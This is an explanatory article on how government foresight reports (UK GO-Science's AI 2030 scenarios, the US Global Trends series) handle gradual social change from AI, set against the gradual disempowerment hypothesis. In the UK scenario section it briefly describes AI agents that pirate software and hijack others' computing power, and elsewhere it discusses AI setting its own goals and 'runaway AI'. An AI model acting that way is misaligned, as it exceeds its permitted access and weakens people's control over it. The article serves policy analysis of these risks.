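# Government foresight reports on the future of AI and how they treat gradual social change

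## What government foresight is, and what counts as gradual change

Government foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to inform decisions now. It does not try to predict which of them will occur. In Britain, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and runs the government's foresight work, has applied it to ageing, wireless networks and the move to net zero emissions. In the United States, the National Intelligence Council did similar work in its Global Trends series. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), a network of nine EU institutions and bodies, also run foresight exercises. All four have published on how artificial intelligence may change the world over the next five to twenty years.

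A war or a cyberattack is easy to include in such a publication because it has a date and a cause. Gradual social change, which here means change that accumulates through many small decisions and has no single triggering event, is harder to include. For example, a firm doesn't replace a bookkeeper who retires, or a housing office lets software rank its waiting list and after a few years nobody there remembers how to rank it by hand. Each decision is sensible on its own and none would make the news, but enough of them together could change who earns a living and who makes decisions.

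### Foresight, forecasts and risk registers

A forecast states what will probably happen, and is most useful when it gives a number, such as a 30% chance of recession next year. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), GO-Science's handbook for civil servants, explains why officials who plan decades ahead want more than forecasts. Most forecasting models extend past trends. An analyst can vary an assumption, such as GDP growth, to get high, middle and low results, but all three assume that the system works in the same way, and over a long period that may change. For example, a model that assumes growth always brings hiring cannot produce a future in which output doubles and employment falls, whatever inputs the analyst chooses.

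Foresight teams usually don't assign probabilities to their scenarios. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) treats the likelihood of each future as out of scope. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and can't be resolved with more data or better calculation. Without probabilities, a minister with money for one programme learns that several futures are plausible but gets no help in ranking them, and nobody can later score the scenarios as they could a weather forecast.

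A risk register lists separate events, such as a flood, a pandemic or an attack on the power grid, and rates each for likelihood and impact. Officials can use it to decide who stockpiles what. But the format is designed for events that either happen in a given period or do not, so it is poorly suited to gradual changes such as the slow loss of a skill, which does not happen on a particular day. The UK government has since tried to address this with a separate analysis of chronic risks, which wear down a society over years.

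The two main forms of foresight report, scenario reports and trend reports, often overlap. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, written so that readers can compare it with other scenarios and test plans against it. A trend report describes long-running developments and their implications, and may include scenarios.

### From trends to scenarios

Foresight work usually begins with horizon scanning. GO-Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* defines this as systematically examining information for threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities beyond the parliamentary term. Foresight teams sort what they find under headings such as political, economic, social and technological so that they don't overlook a field.

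Workshop participants then place the drivers of change on a grid according to how much each matters to the policy in question and how certain its outcome is. Important drivers with a fairly certain outcome call for action now. Those that matter little are put on a watch list or set aside. The rest, which are both important and hard to foresee, are called critical uncertainties, and scenarios are built from them.

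For each critical uncertainty, the group writes an axis of uncertainty, a scale between two extreme but plausible outcomes. In GO-Science's example, productivity growth could run from high and steady to low and fluctuating. The group then picks two independent axes and crosses them to form four quadrants, each a future world to describe. The handbook suggests at least eight to twelve people, four or five hours, and a horizon of ten to twenty years or more. It also warns against giving the pleasant name to the preferred future. The net zero project crossed social cohesion and institutional trust with growth and technical progress, and named its four futures Slow Lane Society, Self-Preservation Society, Metropolitan Society and Atomised Society.

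In the last step, the stress test, each scenario goes to a separate group, which treats it as the real world and judges every policy option robust, redundant or in need of modification. The facilitator stops anyone from changing the scenario to make a favourite policy work. An option that works in every scenario can go ahead, and one that works only in some becomes a contingency plan or is revised.

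For example, a hypothetical county council must decide whether to close its staffed benefits offices, and it wants the decision to remain sound until 2040. Participants in its workshop choose two critical uncertainties: how much clerical work AI will do, and whether residents will accept decisions made by software.

| | Residents accept decisions by software | Residents insist on a human decision |
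|---|---|---|
| AI does little clerical work | Sorting Office: software files the claims, clerks still decide most of them, and few people complain | Full Counter: clerks decide everything, and the council cannot hire enough of them |
| AI does most clerical work | Empty Counter: software settles nearly every claim, and hardly anyone visits an office | Rubber Stamp: software does the work, and a few clerks sign the results because residents demand it |

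Closing every office works in the Empty Counter future. It fails in Full Counter and Rubber Stamp, where people want to see someone in person, and it needs changes in Sorting Office, where the clerks still need somewhere to work. Keeping one staffed office per town works in three futures and wastes some money in the fourth, so the council would probably choose that and set a date to review the decision.

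The two axes in the example may not be independent, a flaw that real exercises can share. Residents who deal with software every week might slowly stop insisting on a person. In that case Rubber Stamp is a stage on the way to Empty Counter, and the table presents two stages of the same change as separate outcomes. Larger exercises combine more than two uncertainties (the first UK scenarios for AI used five) and rely on morphological analysis, which lists the possible outcomes of several factors and then removes inconsistent combinations.

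### The gradual disempowerment hypothesis

These methods help organise thinking about change, but they contain no theory of how a society might gradually reach a state its members would not have chosen. The best-known theory of that kind for AI comes from safety research. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation, without any AI system plotting or seizing anything. It is the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which went online in January 2025.

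The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because people vote and buy things, and partly because institutions depend on them. A government funded by income tax has reason to keep its population healthy, educated and employed. Firms need staff who might resign and customers who have wages to spend, and an army needs soldiers who will obey. Even rulers and managers who are not kind therefore have reason to serve people.

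If AI became a cheaper or better alternative to people in most of these roles, including decision-making, art and companionship, each firm or ministry would have good reasons of its own to switch, and any that refused would fall behind competitors that did. As more of them switched, institutions would depend less on people. People would lose first wages and then a say in economic decisions. Machine-made culture would increasingly shape what they enjoy and believe. The state could draw its revenue from automated production and run its offices with AI, so it might become very effective while needing its citizens' consent less and less.

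The three domains also affect one another. Wealth buys political influence and pays for culture, and when a culture sees handing decisions to machines as normal, laws that do so are easier to pass. Kulveit and colleagues think the drift could become impossible to reverse, because people would have lost the means to stop it by the time they wanted to.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as a build-up of lesser disruptions that weakens a society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. In its flowchart of the economic path, AI becomes capable, its use spreads, people lose viable jobs, and they can no longer afford to live. Since no single agent or defining event causes this, much of the remedy has to come downstream, in how a country integrates AI and meets people's basic needs. The disempowerment hypothesis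 does not require a critical event at all, and in it the power supply keeps working and shops may stay full.

The main objection is that people would still own the assets, cast the votes and write the laws. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online domain-by-domain critique of the paper, grants that human labour may lose its value and wages may end. But it argues that some people would still own capital and earn a large income from it. With that income and their own AI advisers, they could presumably protect their interests in culture and politics too. The critique takes seriously a version of the paper's argument in which AI systems are somewhat out of line with human wishes but don't seek power, though it says only "hmm maybe this is plausible".

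The paper's answer is that ownership and law depend on enforcement. A share certificate, for example, has value because a state enforces it. Once most people have no wage to fall back on, their livelihoods depend on that enforcement. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but a person living only on investments or a state payment would have no other income. Formal authority can also outlast real authority by centuries. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king has no say in how the government spends it.

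David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, made the same comparison in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin. He described a small remnant of people who hold legal title to a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's, but who produce nothing and make no decisions in it. He thought it was unclear whether anyone would keep respecting their title. He did not consider the bad outcome certain, because keeping humans alive would be very cheap by then.

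The royal example also supports the opposite conclusion, however, because English kings lost their power through open conflict and the threat of it rather than through quiet administrative change. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up power with those cases in mind. If AI threatened the position of whole populations, one would expect them to fight back. This is Jedlička's (2026) main criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* He finds that Kulveit and colleagues, like the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in her scenario of accumulating harms, include only feedback that reinforces the danger and leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest, organised opposition or a change in how people understand what is happening to them. On his account, the largest disruption might come from society's reaction to the expected arrival of advanced AI, possibly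 before the technology arrives.

Jedlička is probably right that the hypothesis doesn't adequately account for conflict. His own argument rests on social theory and on historical analogies that he calls mainly heuristic, so it suggests that resistance is likely but doesn't show that it would succeed. Much of the resistance that worked in the past did so because people could withhold something, such as labor from a factory or taxes from a government. If the hypothesis is right about dependence, automation would weaken these forms of resistance first.

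Neither side has measurements that would decide the matter. The Kulveit paper appeared in a conference category for arguments, and it should count as a hypothesis with a clear mechanism. The objection about ownership may show that some humans would keep control, but not that most would, because only a small fraction of people own enough capital to live on.

### Five dynamics and three questions

Government reports seldom set out the full hypothesis, but they discuss parts of it under other names. To compare the reports by the same criteria, this reference uses its own checklist of five dynamics. The checklist draws on the hypothesis and is not a standard of the foresight profession.

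1. Loss of paid work. This includes labour displacement, in which workers lose jobs or job openings because AI does the work. Posts that employers never advertise count as much as dismissals.
2. Delegation of decisions. People hand judgements to AI systems until they are "out of the loop", without meaningful oversight of what a system decides or does, even if someone still signs the form.
3. Concentration of wealth and power, whether in a few companies, a few countries or the owners of capital generally.
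4. Weakening of skills, relationships and shared information. People may stop practising what machines do for them, turn to machines for company, or lose a common body of facts to argue from.
5. Weakening of the state's accountability to citizens, as governments come to need their taxes, labour and consent less.

A report can mention all five dynamics and still contain little about gradual change, so three questions apply to each report. Does it identify the dynamic, under any name? Does it explain the mechanism, meaning who does what and why the change continues once it has begun? Does the dynamic drive the future the report describes, or appear only as a result?

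The last question is the hardest to judge, but the invented county offers an example. In Empty Counter, the clerks have gone. If the council's report merely notes that few people can now process a claim by hand, the loss of skill is only a result, a detail added to a future that the two axes had already fixed. Suppose instead that the report described a council that cannot switch the software off after a run of bad decisions because it has lost its clerks. Residents who complain find no official able to overrule the software, and they eventually give up complaining. The loss of skill would then cause later events in the scenario, and a council that read the report would have a reason to keep some clerks in practice while it still could.

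## The US Global Trends reports, from 1997 to their end in 2025

Global Trends was a series of public reports in which American intelligence analysts described how the world might change over the next fifteen to twenty years. The National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the US intelligence agencies, published the first in 1997 and another every four or five years. It timed them for the start of a presidential term, when officials draft a national security strategy. In the foreword to the seventh report, *Global Trends 2040* (2021), the analysts wrote that they do not advocate policies and that their view is not the official view of the agencies.

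The council seems to have been better at noticing slow developments than at imagining the events they led to. The Washington Times (2012) pointed out that one early edition's passage on terrorism discussed "military and diplomatic facilities abroad" but mentioned neither al-Qaeda nor a possible attack on American soil. In the same article, the political scientist Michael Horowitz said that people in the 1990s had clearly seen the threat from non-state groups growing but lacked the imagination to foresee something like 9/11. With Covid-19, the council conceded that its analysts had underestimated how much a pandemic would disrupt, although earlier editions had forecast new diseases and even included pandemic scenarios. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that the series should have been well suited to changes such as the slow loss of paid work, which don't require analysts to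 foresee a single event.

The 2012 edition, *Global Trends 2030*, already listed manufacturing and automation, which covered robotics and 3D printing, as one of four groups of key technologies, according to *Reflections on Global Trends 2030* (2014), an online commentary. The council expected that "the rate of change will accelerate in the future". But two of its four "megatrends" were individual empowerment and the diffusion of power, and it thought technology was speeding up both. It therefore expected technology to give individuals more influence, the reverse of what the disempowerment hypothesis predicts.

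The National Intelligence Council's 2017 edition, *Global Trends: Paradox of Progress*, was gloomier about the state. It said that "governing is getting harder" and predicted that people would demand security and prosperity from governments that had flat revenues, distrustful and polarised publics, and a growing list of new problems. Four years later, the council made this mismatch between what people demand and what governments can deliver a central part of its argument.

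### How the council built Global Trends 2040

The Strategic Futures Group, a team within the council, produced the 2021 edition. Its staff reviewed the earlier editions, commissioned research and talked to people outside the intelligence world, including high school students in Washington, civil society organisations in Africa and business leaders in Asia.

The National Intelligence Council built its argument in three stages. It started with four structural forces: demographics, the environment, economics and technology. The analysts chose these because they shape much of what follows and because there is enough data to project them with reasonable confidence. World population, for example, should reach about 9.2 billion by 2040. The second stage covers "emerging dynamics", meaning how societies, states and the international system respond to those forces. The analysts were less sure of these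 responses because they depend on choices people have yet to make. In the third stage, they identified the main uncertainties and wrote five scenarios.

South Korea can illustrate how the stages connect. Its working-age population is expected to shrink by 23 percent over two decades if the retirement age stays the same. This structural force slows growth while the cost of supporting older people rises. The emerging dynamic is that the government has less money to spend, while citizens have come to expect rising living standards. In one scenario, governments in that position win back public trust, and in another they are too divided to act.

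Three questions shaped the scenarios:

- How severe will global challenges be?
- How will states and other actors engage with the world?
- What will states prioritise?

These are too open-ended to form a grid like the one the invented county used. None of them is about how capable AI will become or how much people will rely on it.

The five scenarios, all set in 2040, are these:

1. **Renaissance of Democracies.** Research partnerships between governments and companies in open societies bring an economic boom, and democratic governments use the proceeds to improve services and fight corruption. China and Russia stagnate under tightening controls, and leading scientists leave for the United States and Europe.
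2. **A World Adrift.** Many economies never fully recover from the pandemic, and debt, ageing and divided politics leave the rich democracies unable to act. China gains influence, especially in Asia, but does not take on global leadership, so problems such as climate change go largely unaddressed.
3. **Competitive Coexistence.** The United States and China restore their trade because each needs the other to prosper, while they go on competing over political influence and technology. A major war is unlikely, but leaders put off the hard choices on climate.
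4. **Separate Silos.** Job losses, trade disputes, and health and terrorist threats push states to raise barriers, and the world splits into blocs around the United States, China, the EU, Russia and a few regional powers. International trade suffers, and some poorer countries caught between the blocs come close to collapse.
5. **Tragedy and Mobilization.** Climate events and environmental damage cause a global food catastrophe, after which the EU and China lead a coalition for far-reaching change. Richer countries help poorer ones through the crisis and then towards low-carbon economies.

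The council described the first three as futures in which challenges gradually worsen, and the last two as more radical breaks. The first three all begin with the pandemic. In Renaissance of Democracies, the vaccine campaign succeeds and draws attention to the value of research. In A World Adrift, the campaign is slow and inefficient, and in Competitive Coexistence, the recovery drags on.

A World Adrift contains the most useful account of gradual change. Environmental, health and economic crises "had emerged gradually and sporadically over the decade", so governments never had the political support or the money for anything beyond emergency relief and short-term stimulus. A slow problem can therefore go untreated even when everyone knows about it. In Separate Silos, decades of job losses in some countries, which the council attributed partly to globalisation, help to bring the barriers up.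 Gradual change drives events in both scenarios, but the council did not make AI the main cause in either.

### Why public demands outgrow what governments deliver

The National Intelligence Council used the word "disequilibrium" for the growing gap between what people expect from governments and what governments can or will deliver. It attributed the gap to both public expectations and government performance.

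On the demand side, people had become richer, better educated and better connected. China's middle class grew from 3.1 percent of the population in 2000 to 52.1 percent in 2018, and the number of internet users worldwide rose from 3 billion in 2014 to 4.54 billion in 2020. People with more free time and more to lose demand more and can organise more easily. They also tend to hold the state responsible for their problems even when they distrust it, so falling trust does not reduce their demands.

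The analysts expected slow economic growth, high debt, ageing populations and climate damage to leave governments with less money and more to do. Technological change makes their work harder because officials struggle to keep up with it. The council cited surveys in 18 Latin American and Caribbean countries, where average satisfaction with democracy fell from 59 percent in 2010 to 40 percent in 2018.

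The analysts expected the widening gap to bring more protest, populism and polarisation, and in the worst cases the collapse of states. They cited a study which found that 60 of the 75 democracies that had declined substantially since 1994 eventually became autocracies. They also expected companies, charities, religious groups and even criminal networks to take over some services that governments failed to provide.

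The council did not expect discontent alone to produce a new system. It thought many states would remain in "an uneasy disequilibrium", with people who dislike the existing order but cannot agree on another. It argued that large shifts in how people govern have historically followed catastrophes such as a major war or an economic collapse, and that even then they needed leaders with persuasive ideas. On this view, slow change mostly leads to deadlock that lasts until a crisis.

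This is nearly the opposite of the path that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In their account, the state could become very effective and stop needing its citizens, whereas the council describes a weak state whose citizens are pressing it harder than ever. The council included the kind of public reaction that Jedlička found missing from the disempowerment hypothesis, but it assumed that the public would keep the means to react. The citizens it describes get much of their strength from decades of rising prosperity, and it did not work out what would happen to their demands if AI removed the wages behind that prosperity.

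### Where AI enters, and where other causes do the work

The most detailed passages on AI concern paid work. The National Intelligence Council cited estimates that automation could eliminate 9 percent of existing jobs within fifteen to twenty years and radically change about a third. Over the previous two decades, machines had mostly replaced people in middle-skill jobs, such as machine operators and office clerks. The council thought doctors, lawyers, engineers and university teachers might be next. It expected the fastest adoption in ageing countries, where companies need to replace or assist a shrinking workforce. At the same level of automation, countries with growing numbers of young workers would see more people displaced or more pressure on wages.

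This account therefore relies heavily on population ageing, which makes automation look fairly harmless because machines take jobs that nobody was available to fill. Automation could still reduce the share of national income paid as wages, but the council did not examine how this would affect taxes or political power.

The analysts expected technology to create more jobs than it destroyed, "judging from past episodes". They cited a World Economic Forum estimate that automation would create 97 million jobs by 2025 and displace 85 million. A separate box on the question "Could 2040 be jobless?" allows that total employment might fall at first if old jobs disappear faster than new ones appear. It ends with the view of some economists that machines could improve so quickly that the losses persist. The disempowerment hypothesis depends on that last possibility, which gets one sentence. Past episodes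 do little to rule it out, because displaced workers then moved to tasks that machines could not do, and it is uncertain whether enough of those tasks will remain with AI.

The National Intelligence Council's analysts gave a weaker account of how decisions are delegated to AI. In the *Technology* chapter, they wrote that the level of human involvement in decisions, "if any", would keep raising ethical concerns, and that opaque systems make unintended bias and unexpected outcomes more likely. They recognized the dynamic but treated it as an ethical matter on which countries will disagree, and did not explain why a manager or an official would hand over a little more each year. They came closer in a nearby passage on shrinking timelines, where they warned that latecomers, especially developing countries, may have to choose technologies before they understand the consequences, because they are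 trying to catch up. Kulveit and colleagues rely on the same competitive pressure. But the council worried that these countries would waste their investment or fall hopelessly behind, and did not consider that they might lose control of the technologies they adopted.

The council treated AI as one of several causes of the concentration of wealth and power. It described "superstar" firms, the largest and most profitable companies in the world, which in 2017 captured about 80 percent of economic profit among companies with annual revenues above $1 billion. It attributed this to high fixed costs, low marginal costs, network effects and machine learning, and expected these to last for two decades. Such conditions can concentrate wealth gradually, because a company that has already built a system can serve another million customers at little extra cost, and in a network business each new customer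 makes the service more attractive to the next. The council expected governments to respond by regulating these firms much like public utilities, or possibly by breaking them up. It also expected countries that could afford to adopt AI early to gain a disproportionate advantage over the rest.

The report's best account of a self-reinforcing change concerns shared information. As people lose trust in institutions, they turn to groups of like-minded people and rely on them to decide what is true. Social media platforms make these groups easier to find and show their members more of what they already believe, which lowers trust in outsiders further. The analysts did not expect fact-checking to stop this, because "identity-based beliefs tend to eclipse truth-seeking". They cited surveys by Edelman, a public relations firm, in which the gap in institutional trust between well-off, educated followers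 of the news and everyone else grew from 5 percentage points in 2012 to 16 in 2021.

AI is a secondary factor in that account. Algorithms choose what people see, and synthetic media make it harder to tell what is real, but the need to belong and the decline in trust would exist without them. The report covers the other parts of this dynamic in less depth. Its discussion of skills is mainly about workers who lack the training for new jobs, not about skills lost through disuse.

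The council connected AI to the state's accountability most clearly when it discussed surveillance. At least 74 countries had adopted AI-enabled surveillance by 2018, using equipment from both Chinese and Western companies. The analysts called the technology double-edged, since a government can use the same system to reduce crime and to repress its critics. They thought digital technology had helped authoritarian regimes last longer, partly by making it cheaper to watch people. Rulers with such technology presumably need fewer loyal police officers and informers, which would be a step towards needing fewer people in general. But the council expected these rulers to keep depending on allies whose loyalty they have to buy, and it noted that citizens use the same technologies to evade controls and organise.

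The council mostly presented AI as helpful to democracies. It cited a study in which AI adds 1.2 percent a year to global GDP if 70 percent of companies adopt some form of it by 2030. Countries that gained from this could offer more services, pay down debt and support their older citizens. In the Renaissance of Democracies scenario, something similar happens and public trust recovers. The scenario assumes that a government with more money will spend it on its citizens, which the disempowerment hypothesis calls into question.

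The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* does consider much more powerful AI. A chart in the print version of its *Technology* chapter runs from antilock brakes and spam filters to artificial general intelligence, a system that would match or exceed human capability. The caption describes the "emergence and capability" of such a system as unclear. The chapter also lists "runaway AI" among existential risks, alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war, and describes all of these as unlikely but high-impact events. The gravest AI danger in the report is therefore an acute one. The gradual dangers appear in other chapters, which usually attribute them to AI together with ageing, debt, globalisation or social media.

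### Horowitz and Tetlock's case for probabilities

Horowitz and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, criticised the series in "Trending Upward", a 2012 article in *Foreign Policy*. The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) reproduced part of it. They began with research suggesting that most experts do only slightly better than chance at predicting events five years ahead. The council was trying to look three or four times as far ahead, and they doubted that anyone could do it well.

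Even so, they thought the council could do better if it gave "more explicit, testable, and accurate probabilities". They contrasted the 1997 edition's prediction that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010 with a later edition's "more generic" prediction that the world would be multipolar by 2025. Anyone could check the first, and Hussein fell from power in 2003. The second is much harder to check, because well-informed people could disagree about whether the world was multipolar in 2025.

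A forecast is easy to score once it has a probability and a clear outcome. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70 percent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question always scores 0.25, so a team that averages less than that over many questions knows something about the events it is forecasting.

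The council's forecasts about AI could not be scored this way as written. In 2021 the council called it "likely" that new technologies would create more jobs than they destroyed over twenty years. Scoring that forecast would require putting a number on "likely" and deciding how to count jobs created by a technology. The scenarios include no probabilities.

The analysts did not assign probabilities to the scenarios because they wanted to widen the range of possibilities that officials consider, and a number can narrow it again. If the council had given A World Adrift a 10 percent chance, a busy official might well have skipped it. *Can’t stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), a reply to Horowitz and Tetlock on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, raised two further problems. A government that acts on a good forecast may change the future and make the forecast look wrong. Precise numbers could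 also give officials unfounded confidence and lead them to overreact to something that was only a probability. The post also suggested that such exercises may reveal more about the present than the future. The 2021 edition gives that view some support, since three of its five scenarios start with the pandemic.

Forecasters can partly solve the first of those problems by stating conditional probabilities, such as the chance that youth employment falls by a tenth if retraining budgets stay as they are. If the government then raises the budgets, the forecast no longer applies, and nobody counts it as wrong. The worry about false confidence is harder to dismiss, though scoring a team's past forecasts is also the most direct way to find out how much confidence the team deserves.

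Horowitz and Tetlock wanted to keep the series. The blog Giddy Minds (2012) quoted their view that the work had value even if it barely improved anyone's knowledge of the future, because it connected intelligence analysts with outsiders and made officials think beyond the day's business. They proposed experiments to see whether accuracy could improve, and would have recommended them even if they were 80 or 90 percent sure that it could not. They argued that a government that regularly makes multibillion-dollar decisions needs only a small gain in accuracy to recover the few million dollars the research would cost. This is a good argument for trying, but the council could not have scored forecasts for 2040 until 2040. It would have had to learn mainly from shorter-range questions, and skill at those may not carry over to change that takes a generation.

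### The closure of the Strategic Futures Group

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, abolished the Strategic Futures Group. Her office, the ODNI, justified the decision in a *Fact Sheet* on a wider reorganisation, claiming that the group had neglected its purpose and that members of a "deep state" within the intelligence agencies had used it to push a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 Global Trends report and concluded that it violated professional standards of analysis. The office said the draft did this to promote a political agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

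Saving money does not seem to have been the main reason for ending the reports. The reorganisation aimed to cut the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) by nearly half and save more than $700 million a year. ODNI listed savings for several other bodies, from $7 million for one centre to $40 million for a university, but gave no figure for the Strategic Futures Group. It also told the intelligence agencies' research arm to work on near-term problems rather than long-term concepts, so the move away from long-range work went beyond one team.

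The fact sheet does not specify which standards the draft broke or quote any of the offending passages. It also fails to separate the charge that the draft broke standards from the charge that it contradicted the president's priorities. Sound analysis can contradict those priorities, and a report that officials are supposed to use to test their strategy has to be able to contradict it. The second charge, even if true, would not show that the analysts had done anything wrong.

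In September, former officials gave the *New York Times* a different explanation, saying that the draft's material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, denied that the series had ever pursued a political agenda. He called Gabbard's remarks about the staff "offensive and wrong" and warned that the country might be less prepared for threats such as climate change.

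Paul Pillar, a retired CIA officer who had served on the council, replied in *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, an article in The National Interest. He argued that Global Trends was probably as far removed from current policy debates as any work by the intelligence agencies, apart from narrow technical assessments, because it looked so far ahead and identified problems without proposing solutions. He also credited earlier editions with foreseeing global pandemics and increased migration.

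Outsiders cannot judge the charge of partisanship without seeing the draft, but the timing of the 2021 report is evidence against it. The analysts need months to prepare an edition and usually release it soon after an inauguration, so they must have done much of the work on that report during Donald Trump's first term. It has a full chapter on the environment and warns that climate change will increasingly endanger national security. If the 2025 draft gave similar warnings, the analysts were continuing what they had done under the same president.

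In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) had proposed a protection against this kind of dispute. They noted that politicians blame intelligence agencies for both false alarms and missed warnings, and they wanted the two parties to agree in advance on how to measure performance. Accuracy scores that both sides could inspect would help show that nobody had distorted the estimates for political reasons. The Strategic Futures Group had no such record in 2025. A good record might not have saved the group, because accuracy scores cannot settle whether climate change belongs in the report, but it would have made the charge of bad analysis easier to test.

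The National Intelligence Council published the 2021 edition, *Global Trends 2040*, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. The 2025 edition would have been the first since chatbots came into wide use. Reviving the series could be difficult, Straight Arrow News noted, because a new administration would have to hire a team and gather material before it could publish anything. To have a report ready for the president who takes office in January 2029, staff would need to start under the current president.

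## The first UK scenarios for frontier AI, 2023 to 2025

GO-Science wrote the British government's first AI scenarios in a hurry, between April and September 2023. It started a few months after ChatGPT came out and finished before the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park that November. The scenarios cover frontier AI, the government's term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The main document for the summit was a discussion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), published on 25 October. GO-Science wrote Annex A of the paper, *Future risks of frontier AI*, which contains short versions of five scenarios for 2030. More than 50 experts contributed to the annex, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

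The full report took much longer to appear. Annex A said it would follow "shortly", and GO-Science dated the cover January 2024, but the government did not add GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) to the discussion paper's web page until 28 April 2025. The update notice gives no reason. The delay made the report somewhat less useful, because each scenario lists "key turning points in 2025", such as a shortage of advanced chips or a collapse in AI investment. The team was looking a year or more ahead when it wrote these lists, but almost four months of 2025 had passed by publication. GO-Science had warned that parts of the work might soon become dated, and it produced revised scenarios in 2026.

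### From 27 uncertainties to five futures

GO-Science combined the workshops described in its *Futures Toolkit* with morphological analysis. The work had four stages.

In the first, researchers and workshop participants listed 27 smaller uncertainties, such as whether AI systems would learn to improve themselves and how far companies would build AI into their work. They grouped these into five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. They treated trends that seemed fairly certain as background to every scenario, including that private and public services would keep building machine learning into their work. A method built on uncertainty gives less attention to slow changes that are predictable but can still be serious.

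In the second stage, the team wrote an axis for each critical uncertainty, looking ahead to 2030.

| Critical uncertainty | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI improves gradually and answers requests under human oversight | An early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) sets its own goals and acts in the physical world |
| Access | Big technology companies control the models | Start-ups and open-source developers, who let anyone download and adapt their models, compete with them |
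| Safety | Safety work falls behind, and some critical systems run on AI that nobody has properly tested | Safety work keeps pace, and AI enters critical systems only where people have good reason to trust it |
| Use | AI plays a small part in daily life, companies and officials ignore the public's views, and people dislike it | AI is part of many daily routines, companies and officials ask for the public's views, and people like it |
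| Geopolitics | Countries withhold resources, and conflict is common | Countries share resources and align their rules |

Each extreme combines several conditions that could occur separately. The use axis pairs heavy use with public consultation and light use with neglect. It therefore omits a country in which people depend on AI for nearly everything and nobody consults them about it, which is roughly what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

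Five axes with two extremes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. In the third stage, the team looked for pairs of extremes from different axes that could not plausibly occur together. This took 40 judgements, four for each of the ten pairs of axes. Rejecting a pair of extremes removes the eight combinations that contain it. The team removed 19 combinations in total, leaving a shortlist of 13.

GO-Science's chapter on method does not list the 19, but the report records which pairs the experts considered most coherent, which is enough to construct an example. In one possible future, the best models are highly capable, open to everyone, safe, popular and subject to close international cooperation. The experts associated high capability with controlled access, because the best models need computing power that few organisations can afford; with weak safety, because safety work tends to lag; and with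 poor cooperation, because countries may start an arms race. They expected open access to go with weak safety and low use, and thought that countries would find it hard to cooperate on a technology that nobody controls. Six of the ten pairs in this future therefore go against the experts' judgement, so the team would probably have removed it. The team would have excluded this future anyway, because it had decided not to include any largely favourable scenario.

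Another combination keeps the capable open models but has weak safety, low use and poor cooperation. Only one pair, high capability with open access, goes against the experts' judgement. This combination was kept and became the scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI. The narrative explains the pair with a chip shortage, which leads open-source developers to look for methods that need less computing power and make a breakthrough that the big companies had not expected.

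The associations the experts identified were only tendencies. AI Disappoints, another of the final five scenarios, combines low capability, controlled access, good safety and low use. Four of the pairings among these outcomes go against the experts' published judgements, so the team must have made exceptions or used other reasons.

Experts then voted on the shortlist and chose five futures that seemed diverse and interesting enough. Such a vote may favour futures with a striking event over those in which things slowly get worse. In the fourth stage, the team wrote the narratives and replaced the extremes with scores from 1 to 5. They assumed no new action by the UK government, so that officials could test their own policies against each future.

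### Where the five scenarios contain gradual change

GO-Science gave the scenarios the following scores. For access, 1 means a few companies control the technology and 5 means it is open to anyone. For safety, 5 is the safest.

| Axis | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
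| Access | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Unpredictable Advanced AI is mostly about acute danger. In the late 2020s, open-source developers combine several narrow systems into agents that plan and act by themselves. The big companies catch up within weeks, but by then attackers have used the new tools against infrastructure and public services. By 2030, intelligence services know of terrorist groups developing biological weapons with them. Academics use the same tools to develop vaccines.

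The concentration of power matters most of the five dynamics here, because well-known developers leave the big companies in protest at it and help bring about the breakthrough. Afterwards, start-ups with highly skilled staff pull ahead and inequality grows. For most of the decade, AI assists workers more than it replaces them. People delegate whole tasks to agents, some of which pirate software and hijack other people's computing power, but the damage comes from accidents and attacks rather than a slow loss of oversight. Disinformation is a minor theme, and the state's accountability to its citizens hardly comes up.

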